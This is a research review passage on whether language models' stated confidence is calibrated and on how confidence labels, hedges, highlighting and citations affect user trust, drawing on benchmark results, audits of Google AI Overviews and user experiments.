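### Whether newer models are better calibrated

The best newer models are well calibrated on some tasks. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence gets 0.1875 on average.

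Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and one of the newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was the worst at 0.367. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so some of these differences reflect how often the models answered correctly.

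*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident at this task, by as much as 29 points. Of the leading models tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by only 0.1 points, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also well calibrated on simple questions about charts in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), where its confidence was 98% and its accuracy was 97%. But a version of the same model overestimated its chances on the mathematical problems by 51 points. Good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another, especially a harder one. A company that tests its confidence label on easy questions could therefore mislead users on difficult ones.

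Questions can also be harder when a model has to find the evidence. Sánchez gave six leading models questions about a collection of financial documents. Their accuracy was between 83% and 89% when they had only the relevant documents, and between 68% and 81% when irrelevant ones were mixed in. He writes that the models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. He also found that several of his conclusions depend on how strictly the automatic grader marks the answers.

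### What stated confidence responds to

Part of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six freely available models before and after this training. The models' average accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose from 68% to 73%, but the average calibration error of their token probabilities also rose, from 0.06 to 0.22.

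They then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They showed each model a question and the same possible answer, placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's, and measured its confidence. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 18 points when they gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose a phrase such as "high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points.

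This is a little surprising, since sycophancy should make models more confident in the user's answers. The models' confidence figures were also inconsistent. Each question had four options and one right answer, so the four figures should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared to be the models' own, the average total was about 200% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

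Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting an answer as the user's before asking the model how sure it is. This improved calibration in their main test, but three-quarters of the answers in that test were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. Stronger support comes from mathematics problems and other questions without preset options, where the method also improved calibration on average.

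A model's stated confidence may also be a better guide to whether it will stick with an answer than to whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and report their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUC. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

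Such a difference could arise even if a model's stated confidence is a genuine but imperfect estimate of correctness, because if the model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will predict its decisions perfectly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for in four models that answered without lengthy reasoning. The remainder still predicted the models' decisions, with a typical AUC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. This is good evidence against the explanation, provided that token probabilities capture most of the information about correctness in a model's confidence.

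In those four models, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. For reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of the seven comparisons. Developers therefore can't assume that either measure is better for their product.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers use two measures for citations:

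citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations / all claims

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Suppose an answer makes 10 claims and has 12 citations. The cited pages fully support seven of the claims, so recall is 70%. Claims with no citation count against recall. Nine of the citations support the claim they are attached to, so precision is 75%. Both measures are necessary because a system could get perfect precision by citing a source only for its most obvious claim, or raise its recall by attaching many links to every sentence.

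Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used these measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, a study of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human raters found an average recall of 51.5% and an average precision of 74.5%. They also rated how useful the answers seemed, and the systems with better citations tended to get lower ratings. One likely reason is that a system that copies closely from a page will cite it accurately but may not answer the question well. With only four systems, other differences between them could explain the pattern. The figures are too old to describe current products.

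### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

The claim that about one in nine statements in Google's AI Overviews lacks support comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into separate claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages:

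| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% before rounding. Human reviewers agreed with the model's verdict on 98 of 100 claims.

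This measure is close to citation recall but more lenient. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages cited in the overview, so a claim passed even if the page that supported it was attached to a different sentence. They did not measure citation precision, so an overview with one source that supported every claim and seven that supported none could get a perfect score.

In other ways 11% may be too high. The researchers could not read pages on social media and video sites, and the figure would fall to 5.3% if those pages supported every claim they might have supported. Weather forecasts also changed between the search and the check, which made some correct claims look unsupported. The searches were not typical, since roughly half were about sports.

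In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result for health. They sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and used a program to check whether the cited pages supported each cited statement. After correcting for the program's errors, they estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements were supported (95% interval 45% to 69%). Many other factual statements had no citation. Counting those as unsupported, as citation recall does, lowers the figure to about 40%, excluding statements whose sources the researchers could not fully read.

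By contrast, Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims, though they had only 74 health overviews. Harder questions explain little of this difference. Before the correction, Agnoli and colleagues' program found support for 52% of cited statements on the simplest questions and 46% on the most complex ones. The standard of support probably matters more, since Xu and colleagues accepted vague support and support from any page in the overview. A reader who clicks the link beside a sentence is checking it more as Agnoli and colleagues did, and will probably find that the page doesn't support it more often than one time in nine.

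### Supported claims and true claims

These audits check whether the cited pages support an answer, not whether the answer is true. A claim can match its source and still be false because the page is wrong or out of date. In one overview that Xu and colleagues checked, one cited source dated the film *Good Grief* to 2023 and another to 2024. If the overview had cited only one of them, that source's year could have counted as supported even if it was wrong. An unsupported claim can also be true, because the model may have learned it in training, or Google may have taken a correct temperature from a weather feed while citing a page that had since changed.

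To test whether overviews with better-supported statements were more accurate, Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against physicians' rubrics. Support and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.01). For accuracy and completeness combined, overviews without citations earned 40% of the available points and those with citations earned 39%. Answers that cite their sources are therefore not necessarily better, at least on health questions.

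Supported statements may still be more likely to be true than unsupported ones. About 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for omissions rather than false statements, and a summary can omit an important warning even if every sentence has a source. The automatic checks also made errors, which would hide a weak relationship between support and truth. To settle the question, researchers would need to grade the same statements for both.

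The quality of the cited sources also did little to predict the quality of the overviews. Agnoli and colleagues rated the cited pages on two sets of criteria for trustworthy health websites, such as named authors and disclosed funding. The correlations with the overviews' scores for accuracy and completeness were −0.05 and 0.10. Readers would learn almost nothing about whether a health answer is accurate and complete from a confidence label based on such criteria.

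## Experiments on confidence labels, percentages and highlighting

Models' confidence figures range from well calibrated to wildly overconfident. The harm from a wrong figure depends on how readers respond to it, and experimental results on this seem to conflict. Confidence indicators raised trust in some experiments, lowered it in others, and helped people catch errors in a few.

### Why better-adjusted trust may not improve decisions

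Some of this research predates chatbots. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had people make predictions with the help of an AI model and showed some of them the model's confidence score for each case. The scores helped people adjust their trust case by case but did not make their decisions more accurate.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only a reader who can find a better one. Suppose a model states its confidence accurately and is right on 90% of 50 easy cases and 60% of 50 hard ones. Someone who always follows it gets 45 + 30 = 75 cases right. If they overrule it on every hard case and get only half of those right on their own, their total falls to 70. If they can look the hard cases up and get 80% right, their total rises to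 85.

In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, people answering difficult multiple-choice questions had little knowledge of their own to add. They gave the same answer as the language model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### High and low confidence on a single answer

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence indicators on 5,151 American adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Each person studied one phone screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was randomly chosen to be right or wrong. The wrong answers contained serious errors, such as recommending watering the plant every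 day or starting the drug at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

The screenshots also differed in what appeared with the answer:

- a plain text label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons with a sentence that sounded sure or unsure
- source icons alone
- nothing

Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence at random, so a high-confidence indicator was no more common on right answers than on wrong ones. Participants did not know this.

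People rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when they saw a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 when they saw a low-confidence one. Actual correctness made almost exactly the same difference, with right answers also averaging 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Both differences are small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and they rated the wrong ones closer to "mostly accurate" than to "partially accurate".

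The interaction between confidence and correctness was not significant, so a high-confidence indicator seems to have improved the ratings of wrong answers about as much as those of right ones. With roughly 1,000 people in each combination, the experiment could have missed a difference of about 0.1 points between the two effects. The result is still the study's clearest evidence that confidence indicators can produce over-trust, because a high label made people believe a wrong answer more than a low label did.

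It is less clear whether a high label is worse than no label. Plain labels earned significantly more trust than percentages, even though most of the people Warren and colleagues had interviewed beforehand preferred percentages. But no indicator changed trust significantly compared with having none. The reported statistics suggest that these comparisons combined the high and low versions of each indicator. If high confidence raised trust by 0.08 points and low confidence lowered it by 0.08, the combined effect would be zero, which would hide the extra trust caused by the high label. The paper does not report a comparison of high labels alone with no label, although the study collected the data for one.

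Warren and colleagues found that the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics. This doesn't support their statement that confidence indicators seemed to have weaker effects on medical questions. People did give medical answers lower ratings overall.

On the next screen, participants learned the right answer and whether the chatbot had given it. After that, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust, but correctness made a large one. Trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. This is only partly reassuring, because people who use a chatbot at home are seldom shown the right answer afterwards.

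Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly, and that designers may do better with cautious indicators. Part of the difference may arise because people who saw high confidence probably started with more trust, so their trust had to drop more to reach the same level. The gap of 0.15 points is as large as the indicator's original effect on perceived accuracy. A small interaction between confidence and correctness is consistent with an extra penalty for confident errors, but it accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation.

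Four of the six authors list Meta as an affiliation, and one of the four has since moved to OpenAI. The acknowledgments credit European Union and Danish research funding. Meta runs its own chatbot, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge chatbots, but the paper gives enough figures for readers to draw their own conclusions, including about the effects that "disappeared".

A bigger limitation is that participants rated one screenshot and had no decision to make, so the study measured trust but not reliance. Someone about to take the drug might pay more attention to the confidence label, or might ignore it and call a pharmacist.

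### Highlighting that lowered trust

Li and Aral had run a similarly large experiment in the spring of 2024, with 4,927 people who matched the US population in gender and ethnicity and roughly in age. Everyone read the same answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as inflation, vaccines and gun control. The answers came from Google's AI search, and the researchers changed only how they looked. They randomly assigned people to six groups of about 800:

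| Group | What they saw | Effect on trust (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answer | The text alone | (comparison group) |
| Traditional search | The same text, presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 |
| Explanation | A short introduction to how AI search works | −0.01 |
| Links | References, some of them invalid | +0.09 |
| Social feedback | The share of users who had found such answers helpful | +0.02 |
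| Highlighting | Colored passages | −0.16 |

Each person rated nine answers, and the main analysis treated those ratings as independent, which made the estimates look more precise than they were. Li and Aral ran a stricter test, shuffling people between groups at random to see how often chance alone would produce such differences. The effect of highlighting easily passed this test, but the difference between AI and traditional search failed it, even though the abstract reports that people trust AI search less.

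Li and Aral describe the highlighting as a display of the AI's confidence, but they added it by hand. They colored statements green if they had valid references and orange if they had found conflicting evidence online. Participants read that green meant Google had found similar content, and that orange meant it had found different content or none. The colors were closer to a fact-check than to a model's estimate of its own confidence, so participants were probably right to trust the orange passages less when they did.

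Some of the highlighted answers had both colors and some had only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low", but their own figures suggest otherwise. If each version appeared about half the time, the average effect of −0.157 breaks down like this:

orange alone = −0.157 − 0.338 / 2 = −0.33

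both colors = −0.157 + 0.338 / 2 = +0.01

So the two-color version hardly changed trust. Even if only a third of the answers had orange alone, the effect of both colors would be just −0.04.

Adding green highlighting to an answer that already had orange raised trust by about a third of a point, which is the opposite of what the abstract implies. No one saw green without orange, so the study didn't test a high-confidence label by itself. The effect of green alone could be larger, because nothing would offset it, or smaller, because green may stand out mainly in contrast to orange.

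In the social feedback group, combining positive and negative feedback hid an effect on trust. On average the feedback changed trust by only 0.02 points, but trust was 0.21 points lower when the feedback was negative than when it was positive. The comparisons by Warren and colleagues could easily have combined opposite effects in the same way.

Highlighting also didn't make people more careful. The highlighting group spent about five seconds less on each answer than the plain group, and people spent less time on answers with only orange highlighting than on those with both colors. They may have dismissed the answer because of the warning instead of examining it. They also had no links to follow and no decision to make, so further effort would have gained them little.

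### Highlighting that marks the errors

In the second car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people had a decision to make. Highlighting doubtful numbers roughly doubled their accuracy on the task that the AI search tool tended to get wrong. It left most other outcomes unaffected, so the warnings did not take away what people liked about the tool.

As expected, the confidence indicators improved these users' decisions, because users who saw a warning could search again and find the right figure in a few queries.

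The highlighting also showed readers what to check. A label of "70% confident" on a whole paragraph leaves the reader to work out which of its claims is shaky, while a colored number needs only one check. How well this works depends on how the system picks what to highlight. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a study of AI-written code by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit was more effective than highlighting the code to which the model had given a low probability.

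In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) found that colors can also raise trust. They showed 104 employees of a large technology company an AI answer about Beyoncé's films, together with a Wikipedia paragraph that participants were to assume was accurate. About half of the answer was wrong; for example, it called *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary. In some versions, colors from red to green showed how well each word or phrase matched the paragraph. Other versions marked only the doubtful parts or added numerical scores.

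People liked the version with color-coded phrases best. Compared with the plain answer, they found its accuracy easier to check and trusted the AI system more. The question was how much they trusted the system, and a system that marks its own errors is more dependable than one that doesn't, so someone could reasonably trust it more while believing fewer of its false statements. The higher trust is therefore not necessarily over-trust, even though the answer was still half wrong.

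The experiment can't show whether they did believe fewer, because people rated the answer's accuracy only once, before they saw any colors. Everyone also saw the plain version first, then the same answer repeatedly with different markings. They had a chance to find the errors before they reached the colored versions, which would make any later version seem easier to check. The participants all worked for one technology company, and most had at least some work or educational experience with AI.

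### Confidence expressed in words

Chatbots can also express confidence in the wording of an answer, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". These phrases need no special display, and readers are less likely to overlook them.

Steyvers and colleagues first had 122 people read language models' answers with their usual explanations, without such phrases, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. People's AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60, a little above chance. The models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

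Another 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely for all three models and both types of question. Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version was a single sentence that gave the answer and the model's confidence.

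Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. Removing a chatbot's confidence labels therefore doesn't eliminate over-trust, because its long explanations still make readers more confident than they should be.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's token probability, with "I am not sure" for low values and "I am sure" for high ones. Each answer had already appeared with all three kinds of wording, so they kept only the ratings from people who had seen the matching one instead of running a new experiment. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated than with the usual explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

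The choice of questions made calibration easy to improve. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and almost any wording that lowered people's confidence would have helped. The improvement in discrimination is better evidence, since AUC doesn't rise when people lower all their ratings equally. Although participants got better at recognizing when the model was wrong, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

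In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer from memory, and allowed them to use the internet. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In one of these groups, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right.

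People with unhedged AI answers got 64% of the questions right. The figure was 73% with first-person hedges and 68% with impersonal ones, and only the first-person improvement was statistically significant. The group without AI got 74% right, which is unsurprising given how often the AI was wrong. Kim and colleagues' estimates of accuracy on right and wrong AI answers can be converted into overreliance and underreliance rates:

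| | Wrong AI answers accepted | Right AI answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI that never hedged | 67% | 12% |
| First-person group: unhedged answers | 56% | 8% |
| First-person group: hedged answers | 48% | 11% |
| Impersonal group: unhedged answers | 67% | 5% |
| Impersonal group: hedged answers | 52% | 17% |
| No AI (gave the same or the opposite answer unaided) | 35% | 22% |

Hedges reduced overreliance, but people still accepted about half of the wrong answers that came with an explicit warning. Some would have made the same mistake alone, but the group without AI did so only 35% of the time.

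Randomly placed hedges made people more accurate because the AI was wrong so often and the internet was a better source. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. With a more accurate AI, random hedges could easily make people less accurate. Impersonal hedges reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 percentage points and increased the rejection of right ones by about 12. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, accuracy would be about 9 points lower for answers with impersonal hedges than for unhedged ones (0.1 × 15.2 − 0.9 × 11.7), and about 2 points lower for answers with first-person hedges.

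Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording of a hedge matters, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that hedging works. Only the first-person group was significantly more accurate than the group that saw no hedges, and the two hedging groups did not differ significantly from each other. The first-person hedges may have made people more cautious about everything the system wrote, since that group also accepted fewer unhedged wrong answers. The impersonal hedges seem to have mainly affected the answers they were attached to.

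People wanted to use the system less when it hedged in the first person (2.91 out of 5) than when it used impersonal hedges (3.36). A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they improved users' accuracy the most.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What people saw | Did it track accuracy? | Outcome measured | Main result |
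|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | High or low confidence on one answer | No, random | Ratings | High confidence made answers seem more accurate than low |
| Li and Aral | Orange passages, with or without green ones | Probably | Ratings | Orange alone lowered trust, and both colors hardly changed it |
| Do and colleagues | Colors on a half-wrong answer | Yes | Ratings | Trust in the system rose |
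| Steyvers and colleagues | "Sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" | No, but yes in the matched subset | Estimated probabilities and people's own answers | Matched wording improved discrimination but not answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Hedges on half of the answers | No, random | People's own answers and ratings | People accepted fewer wrong answers |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Highlighted numbers | Yes, on the hard task | Choices | People caught more errors |

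Much of the disagreement comes from treating warnings and assurances alike. Warnings, such as orange passages or "I'm not sure", lower trust, while assurances, such as green passages or "high confidence", seem to raise it. A study that shows mostly warnings will find that confidence indicators reduce trust, and one that averages the two may find no effect. The results of Warren and colleagues and of Li and Aral are compatible on this point.

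How to interpret a change in trust depends on whether the indicator was accurate. Li and Aral's participants were responding to real evidence when they lost trust in disputed claims. In the study by Warren and colleagues, participants gave higher ratings to answers with high confidence, but had no way of knowing that the confidence level was assigned at random. Kim and colleagues cite a study of a music recommendation AI by Radensky and colleagues, in which accurate confidence signals raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance.

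People's trust ratings can also differ from their decisions. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people rated the system's trustworthiness almost the same on a questionnaire with first-person hedges (3.86 out of 5) as without them (3.90), but they accepted far fewer wrong answers with the hedges. A researcher using only the questionnaire would have concluded that the hedges had no effect. Do and colleagues found a rise in trust, but people could still have trusted the system's errors less.

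Decisions improved where people could find a better answer. Users of the car-buying tool could search again, and Kim and colleagues' participants had the internet. The people tested by Steyvers and colleagues had to rely on what they already knew, and their answers did not improve. This isn't a strict rule, because Kim and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which showing people numerical confidence improved their performance at classifying the sentiment of texts and answering questions.

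### How strong the case against labels is

There is good evidence that people respond to confidence indicators whether or not the indicators are accurate. Warren and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all varied the confidence shown independently of correctness, and people followed it each time. People will therefore trust a wrong answer more when it is marked "high confidence" than when it is marked "low confidence", which is a risk because models can be overconfident on hard questions.

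There is much weaker evidence that a high-confidence label makes people trust wrong answers more than they would without a label. Li and Aral's results for green highlighting give some support for this, but only in combination with orange. Rezaeian and colleagues found that clinicians' trust rose slightly with high confidence, but the rise could have been due to chance. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment with trivia questions as evidence that confident phrasing can worsen overreliance.

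In Kim and colleagues' data, however, people were no more likely to accept unhedged wrong answers when the system hedged half of its answers, even though the unhedged ones looked confident by comparison. People accepted 67% of the unhedged wrong answers in the impersonal group, the same share as in the group that saw no hedges, and 56% in the first-person group. These estimates are imprecise, and leaving out a hedge is a much weaker assurance than a green label.

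The effects on ratings are also small. In the study by Warren and colleagues, people rated answers labelled high confidence about a sixth of a standard deviation higher than those labelled low confidence. If people accept any answer they rate above a certain point, and half of the wrong answers pass that point with a low-confidence label, about 57% would pass it with a high-confidence label. That increase is worth avoiding for medical advice, but it is minor compared with the over-trust that exists without any label. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers from an AI that gave no indication of confidence.

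Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more right answers. A label accurate enough to avoid this would be useful. None of these experiments tested a real product's confidence labels on its real mix of right and wrong answers, so they can't show how many existing labels are that accurate.

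## Experiments on citations and source links

Unlike a confidence label, a citation gives readers something to check, but most people in these experiments didn't open the links. For them, a link could only be a sign that evidence existed. In two experiments, links raised people's trust in AI answers, apparently even when some of the links were bad. In a third, links led people to accept fewer wrong answers. This difference may be partly because the third experiment used only good links and recorded people's decisions as well as their ratings.

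### Citations on answers to people's own questions

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people recruited online ask ChatGPT-4 ten questions of their own choosing. The answers were at most three sentences long. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. Each citation was a number after the answer, and hovering over it revealed a web address. Some people got valid citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got random ones, taken from other participants' questions. After each answer, people rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

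Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The rise of about 0.4 points is small, at a sixth of a standard deviation. Ding and colleagues treated the roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. If ratings from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the true margin of error would be almost twice the reported one. The effect of citations would probably remain after correcting for this. Answers with citations also took slightly longer to appear, which might have affected trust.

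Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one. The difference was 0.07 points, but even the study's optimistic calculation does not rule out an increase of up to about 0.26 points. Voters in the study by Miroyan and colleagues favored answers with more citations, but those answers also differed in content.

Random citations earned significantly less trust than valid ones. In a statistical model that also accounted for age, education and other characteristics, having citations raised trust by 0.394 points and having random ones lowered it by 0.268. Taken at face value, this puts answers with random citations slightly above those with none:

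random citations compared with none = 0.394 − 0.268 = +0.13 points

The model doesn't fit the averages, though. About 44% of the people who saw citations saw random ones, so the model implies that answers with citations scored about 0.28 points higher than those without, but the averages differ by 0.41 points. This may be because the researchers' data also marked some people who saw no citations as "random". In that case, the effect of random citations would be closer to +0.26 points. Neither estimate is clearly above zero after accounting for the repeated ratings.

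The only direct comparison that Ding and colleagues report doesn't support the claim in their abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". Answers whose random citations people had checked averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant. The comparison leaves out the random citations that nobody checked, which were the great majority.

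The experiment's design is a better reason to believe the abstract. Until someone hovers over it, a random citation looks exactly like a valid one, so it should raise trust just as much. The reported gap between valid and random citations is therefore puzzling. People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). For those answers alone to produce the overall gap of 0.27 points, the gap among them would have to be about 2.7 points, which is implausible given the average of 7.55. Seeing a bad citation might have lowered trust in later answers, but Ding and colleagues tested for this and found no significant effect. Some of the gap is probably due to chance differences between the people in the two groups.

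Nobody graded the answers, so the study can't show whether people trusted them too much. But the citations were added after ChatGPT had written the answers, so if unchecked citations raise trust, they do so without making the answers more accurate.

### Why checking went with lower trust

People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues expected this based on the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means not monitoring them.

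The abstract reports "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", but the study can't establish that checking lowered trust, because participants chose when to check. Some may have checked because they already doubted the answer, while others may have trusted it until they saw an irrelevant web address. Hard questions or a sceptical temperament could also have led to both more checking and lower ratings. Each participant gave a single rating after having the chance to check, so there is no earlier rating to show whether the doubt or the checking came first.

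An experiment could settle this by asking a random half of the participants to open the citations, then comparing the two halves' trust separately for good and bad citations. Ideally, opening the citations would raise trust when they are good and lower it when they are bad.

The study counted people as checking a citation if they only hovered over its number, and it doesn't show how many went on to read a page. Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 hovered over at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one citation. People who saw five may have been more curious, or they may have been more likely to move the mouse over a number by accident because there were more of them.

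### One bad link among good ones

In Li and Aral's experiment, the 785 people who saw Google's AI answers with clickable links trusted them 0.09 points more on the seven-point scale than people who saw the same answers without links. The effect narrowly passed the stricter test based on reshuffling the groups (p = 0.03). People who saw links were also slightly more willing to share the answers with a friend.

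For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral prepared a second version of the answer with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each person saw the bad version for three of the seven questions. Trust was only 0.02 points lower with the bad link, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data rule out an overall drop of more than about 0.06 points, but for irrelevant links alone the drop could have been well over 0.1.

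Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust "even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken". This holds for answers with one bad link among several good ones. An answer with only broken links might earn less trust, at least among people who clicked more than one link.

Few people seem to have clicked much. Those with links made only about one extra click for every three answers, and some of those clicks may not have been on links, because the count covered the whole page. They also spent six seconds longer per answer, mostly on the first three questions. People paid the most attention to the first answer, but those whose first answer had a bad link did not trust it significantly less.

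The strongest evidence of over-trust comes from an answer that Li and Aral didn't alter. For the query "government policy to fight inflation", Google's answer included raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for *deflation*, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding links to this answer significantly raised people's trust in it, even though the source's title should have been a warning.

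Links also significantly raised trust in the answers about jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police. The effect was not significant for the other six topics, which were gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines and climate change. Trust in the climate change answer was already the highest of the nine, which left less room for improvement, but that cannot explain the result for gun control, where trust was lowest. A test across all nine topics suggests that the differences in effect were not just chance, but they follow no obvious pattern.

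The effect was larger for people without a college degree, people outside the technology industry and Democrats. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, describe less educated and less tech-savvy people as more vulnerable to errors in AI search. But all three groups trusted AI answers less than their counterparts to begin with, so links narrowed the gap. Whether links made them too trusting or just less suspicious depends on how accurate the answers were. Li and Aral also list people with little AI experience as vulnerable, although they found no significant difference by how often people used AI.

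### Links that helped people reject wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. In 11 cases someone reached the right answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those the person had checked sources.

They then ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. An invented AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, three source links or both. The links went to real, relevant pages, and participants could not search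 the internet themselves.

| What Theta provided | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence when Theta was right (1–7) | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

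Without sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions on which the wrong answer sounded more plausible. Adding sources to an answer with no explanation lowered the overreliance rate from 78% to 68% and the underreliance rate from 33% to 27%. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources were more helpful because they made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant.

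People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted it. This was true of three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. For example, one included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of these wrong answers, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose naturally on only three questions, so other features of those questions could account for part of the difference. Still, it makes sense that people would use evidence they could see without clicking.

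### How the same links can reassure and correct

Kim and colleagues found that people were more confident in their own final answers when they had sources, even when Theta was wrong. This doesn't necessarily show over-trust, because someone who opened a link, found that Theta was wrong and chose the other answer had good reason to feel surer.

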